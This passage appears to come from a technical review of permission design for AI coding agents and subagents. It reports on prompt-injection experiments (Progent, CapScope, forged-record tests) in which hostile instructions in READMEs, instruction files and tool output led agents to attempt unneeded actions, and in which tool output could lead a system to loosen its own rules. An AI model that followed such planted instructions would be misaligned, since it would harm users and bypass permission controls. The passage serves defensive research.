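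Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark with tasks such as email and banking, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark, ASB. Agents completed about as many of the users' own tasks as before. In these tests Progent automatically approved every request for more permissions, to imitate a careless user. No attack on AgentDojo succeeded when a person reviewed the initial rules and each added permission.

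Shi and colleagues also tested a simpler defence in which a language model chooses the necessary tools at the start and removes the others. It blocked more legitimate work and let through more attacks than Progent, because it couldn't allow a tool for one purpose and forbid it for another. A Claude Code subagent's tool list has the same weakness.

Only 6% of the proposed rule changes added permissions and so needed approval. The number of prompts a user would see also depends on how many rule changes a task involves. At that rate, a task with 50 changes would produce three prompts on average, and one with five would usually produce none.

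One test used a coordinator agent and six specialist agents for areas such as banking and travel. Without Progent, attacks on this group succeeded slightly less often than attacks on a single agent, and the group completed slightly fewer tasks. Shi and colleagues suggest that isolation between the specialists explains both results. Adding Progent stopped more than 95% of the attacks that had succeeded without it. All seven agents shared one set of rules, so the result supports restricting the task as a whole but doesn't show whether separate limits for each agent would help further.

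*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that people make mistakes when they write Progent's rules by hand, and that hostile text in a tool's output could lead the system to loosen its rules. The approval step prevents the loosening only if the approver notices the problem.

It is also unclear how well these results apply to coding. An email that tells an assistant to contact a stranger is suspicious, but a README that tells it to run a command is normal. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes that repository documentation often contains real commands, and that nobody has shown how well designs of this kind work there. CapScope offers some early evidence on this question.

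### A controlled test in a coding agent

In *Authority Is Not a String*, Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) compared shared permissions with separate permissions for each agent. They added their system, CapScope, to Pi, an open-source coding agent.

Before any agent reads the contents of a file, CapScope asks a language model which permissions the whole task will need. The model sees only the user's request and the names of the project's files. The harness checks the answer and fixes the result as the task's ceiling, *D*. When an agent starts a subagent, it requests permissions for it, and the harness grants only those that *D* covers:

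*E*(subagent) = requested permissions ∩ *D*

The limit for the root agent's subagents is *D*, not the root agent's own permissions. A read-only root agent can therefore give a subagent permission to edit, which strict shrinking wouldn't allow.

The researchers used five small Python projects, each with one bug. An orchestrator gave work to a runner that ran the tests, a patcher that edited the code and a verifier that ran the tests again. Every run included a hostile instruction in a README, an instruction file, a skill file, a source comment or test output. The instruction was to take an action that would be normal in other maintenance work, such as writing to a project file, but was unnecessary for this repair.

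| Permissions | Runs in which the attack succeeded | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| One fixed list of forbidden actions for all tasks | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| Rules written for the task and shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope, with separate permissions for each agent | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

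The fixed list made almost no difference because it covered dangers such as reading password files, while Bouras and colleagues deliberately chose attacks that used ordinary project actions. This result doesn't justify dropping a deny rule for `git push`, which would still block that command.

Rules written for the task worked better, but the patcher and the runner shared them. Because the patcher had to edit source files, the runner could edit them too. With CapScope, a runner that read a hostile instruction in the test output couldn't make the requested edit. The model still attempted the attacker's action in 34 of the 75 CapScope runs, so the improvement came from the harness refusing the calls rather than from better judgement by the model.

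All three successful attacks on CapScope came through `AGENTS.md`, an instruction file that the agent loads automatically. Attacks could still succeed if a permission was wider than the subtask needed, or if the hostile text influenced which permissions the orchestrator requested for a subagent.

CapScope completed four fewer repairs than the unrestricted agents, a gap small enough to be chance. It completed exactly as many as the shared task rules. The seven runs it failed had different causes:

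- In two, the ceiling left out permission to edit the source file, so the patcher couldn't make the repair.
- In two, the runner found the correct edit, but nobody passed it to an agent that could make it.
- In three, the tests passed, but the session ran out of time and counted as a failure.

The clearest drawback of CapScope was that runs took more than twice as long on average as those with unrestricted agents. Five runs that reached the 15-minute limit raised the average, and the median for CapScope was 208 seconds. Some of the delay came from agents that kept trying after a refusal, as they did in 27 of the 34 runs where the model attempted the attacker's action. A user could have ended such a run at the first attempt, but the experiment did not include human approval.

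Every run contained an attack, so the experiment can't show how much narrow permissions hinder ordinary work. Agents might finish faster without a hostile instruction to distract them, or they might still lose time to missing permissions. All the agents used one model, qwen3.5-flash, and the projects were small. The necessary permissions would be harder to predict for a large migration.

CapScope also needs a sandbox, because a runner that may only run tests still executes the project's own code, which could write files or read secrets. CapScope's rules for reading files don't fully protect confidential data either, because search commands in the shell aren't limited to the permitted folders.

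### When the root agent can't read the evidence

A narrow grant can make a session less reliable if it prevents the root agent from checking its subagents' work. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) asked Claude Code and Codex questions about fictional records stored in files. They added forged records that supported a wrong answer, but left the genuine record in place.

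The root agent read the files itself in one condition and relied on a subagent in the others. The researchers removed the root agent's file tools in Claude Code, but in Codex they could only instruct it to delegate. The table gives the number of wrong answers out of 180 for two types of forgery: a note signed by a senior archivist, and a set of five documents that supported one another.

| Product and forgery | Root agent reads the files | Weaker subagent reads them | Equally strong subagent reads them |
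|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, archivist's note | 1 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, five documents | 1 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, archivist's note | 0 | 44 | 1 |

The errors appeared when a weaker model read the evidence and the root agent saw only that model's report. The last column shows that delegation alone didn't cause them. The forgeries had visible flaws, including the lack of a line that every genuine record contained. With the five documents, Claude Code's root agent noticed the missing line in all 180 runs when it read the files itself, while the weaker subagent's report mentioned it in only 96.

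In a smaller test without any remedies, the system gave the wrong answer in 15 of 40 runs. Requiring the subagent to quote the original record reduced this to 3, and a warning that the files might be unreliable reduced it to 1. When the researchers told the root agent to read the record itself, it made no errors.

The paper's title overstates the result. With the five documents, the weaker model gave 136 wrong answers alone and 75 as part of the system. A strong root agent isn't always a safeguard, since Codex's root agent accepted another type of forgery in 172 of 180 runs when it read the files itself.

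The attack also failed in a code repository, where a quick search could check the claim, so the result is less worrying for questions such as whether a function exists. It may matter more for claims that are hard to check in the code, such as why a team introduced a limit on refunds. Permission to read project files lets the root agent check a report without giving it any new way to change the project, so removing that permission would be a poor choice.

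### What nobody has measured

Searches of arXiv for 2025 and 2026 found no controlled comparison of broad and narrow grants for subagents in Codex or Claude Code. The only such comparison they found in any coding agent was CapScope's experiment. Wang and Mannby used both products, but they measured answers to questions rather than changes to code.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that the field has no agreed way to judge least privilege. It recommends measuring wrongly refused actions, delays and the burden on users, as well as the attacks prevented. *Ajar* (2026) measures how much unnecessary privilege (the set *G* − *N*) five defences, including Progent and Claude Code's `auto` mode, leave open.

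The evidence on token use, time and interruptions is also incomplete. OpenAI says subagent work uses more tokens than a comparable single-agent run, but gives no figure, and the extra use applies to broad and narrow grants alike. Xu and colleagues measured the extra tokens their defences used, but only on office tasks. Bouras and colleagues report time and completed repairs, but they ran their tests with approval switched off, so their results can't show how often narrow permissions would interrupt a user.

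A useful test would run agents with broad grants and agents with narrow grants on the same coding tasks, with and without an attack, and count the tokens used, the approval prompts and the tasks that failed because of a missing permission.

### When each kind of grant fits

The choice depends on how likely an attack is and how its damage compares with the cost of a failed task. CapScope's results allow a rough calculation. Compared with unrestricted agents, it prevented 44 attacks in 75 runs and completed four fewer repairs. If a fraction *q* of tasks contains an attack like these, narrow grants are worthwhile when:

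*q* × 44 × damage from one attack > 4 × cost of one failed task

If one task in 1,000 contains such an attack, the attack has to do more damage than about 91 failed tasks. If each task takes ten minutes to repeat, that is around 15 hours of work. A leaked signing key could easily do more damage than that, while an unwanted edit that the user can undo would do much less. The calculation assumes that narrow grants cause failures equally often with or without an attack, and it leaves out delays and ordinary mistakes by agents.

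| Condition | A broad grant fits better when | A narrow grant fits better when |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | All the material comes from people the user trusts | An agent reads web pages, issues or outside libraries |
| Write access | Agents work in separate copies that the user can discard | Agents share files or can change a live system |
| Secrets | No agent can reach passwords or keys | An agent needs a credential for part of the job |
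| Unattended runs | A sandbox contains everything the agents can affect | Agents can publish, pay or delete without a person noticing |
| Cost of a blocked task | A failed run wastes hours and its needs are hard to predict | The user can add a missing permission and try again |

Untrusted input poses the most risk to the agent that reads it. That agent can usually work without a shell or editing tools, and the root agent should check its findings before another agent acts on them.

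Grants should be narrowest for secrets, because nobody can undo a leak. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* recommends that a separate service give an agent a short-lived credential for each operation, so that the agent never holds a lasting key. It also recommends basing permissions on the task, so that an agent asked to fix a failing test can't change the system that releases the software.

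Unattended runs make both kinds of error worse because nobody is there to stop an attack or grant a missing permission. For an overnight job, a user could give the agents broad permissions inside a container with a copy of the project, no secrets and no network access. The agents can install packages already stored there and edit any file in the copy, and the user can review the changes in the morning before merging them. If the job also has to deploy the result, the user can leave that step to a separate agent that can only deploy, and require approval before it runs.
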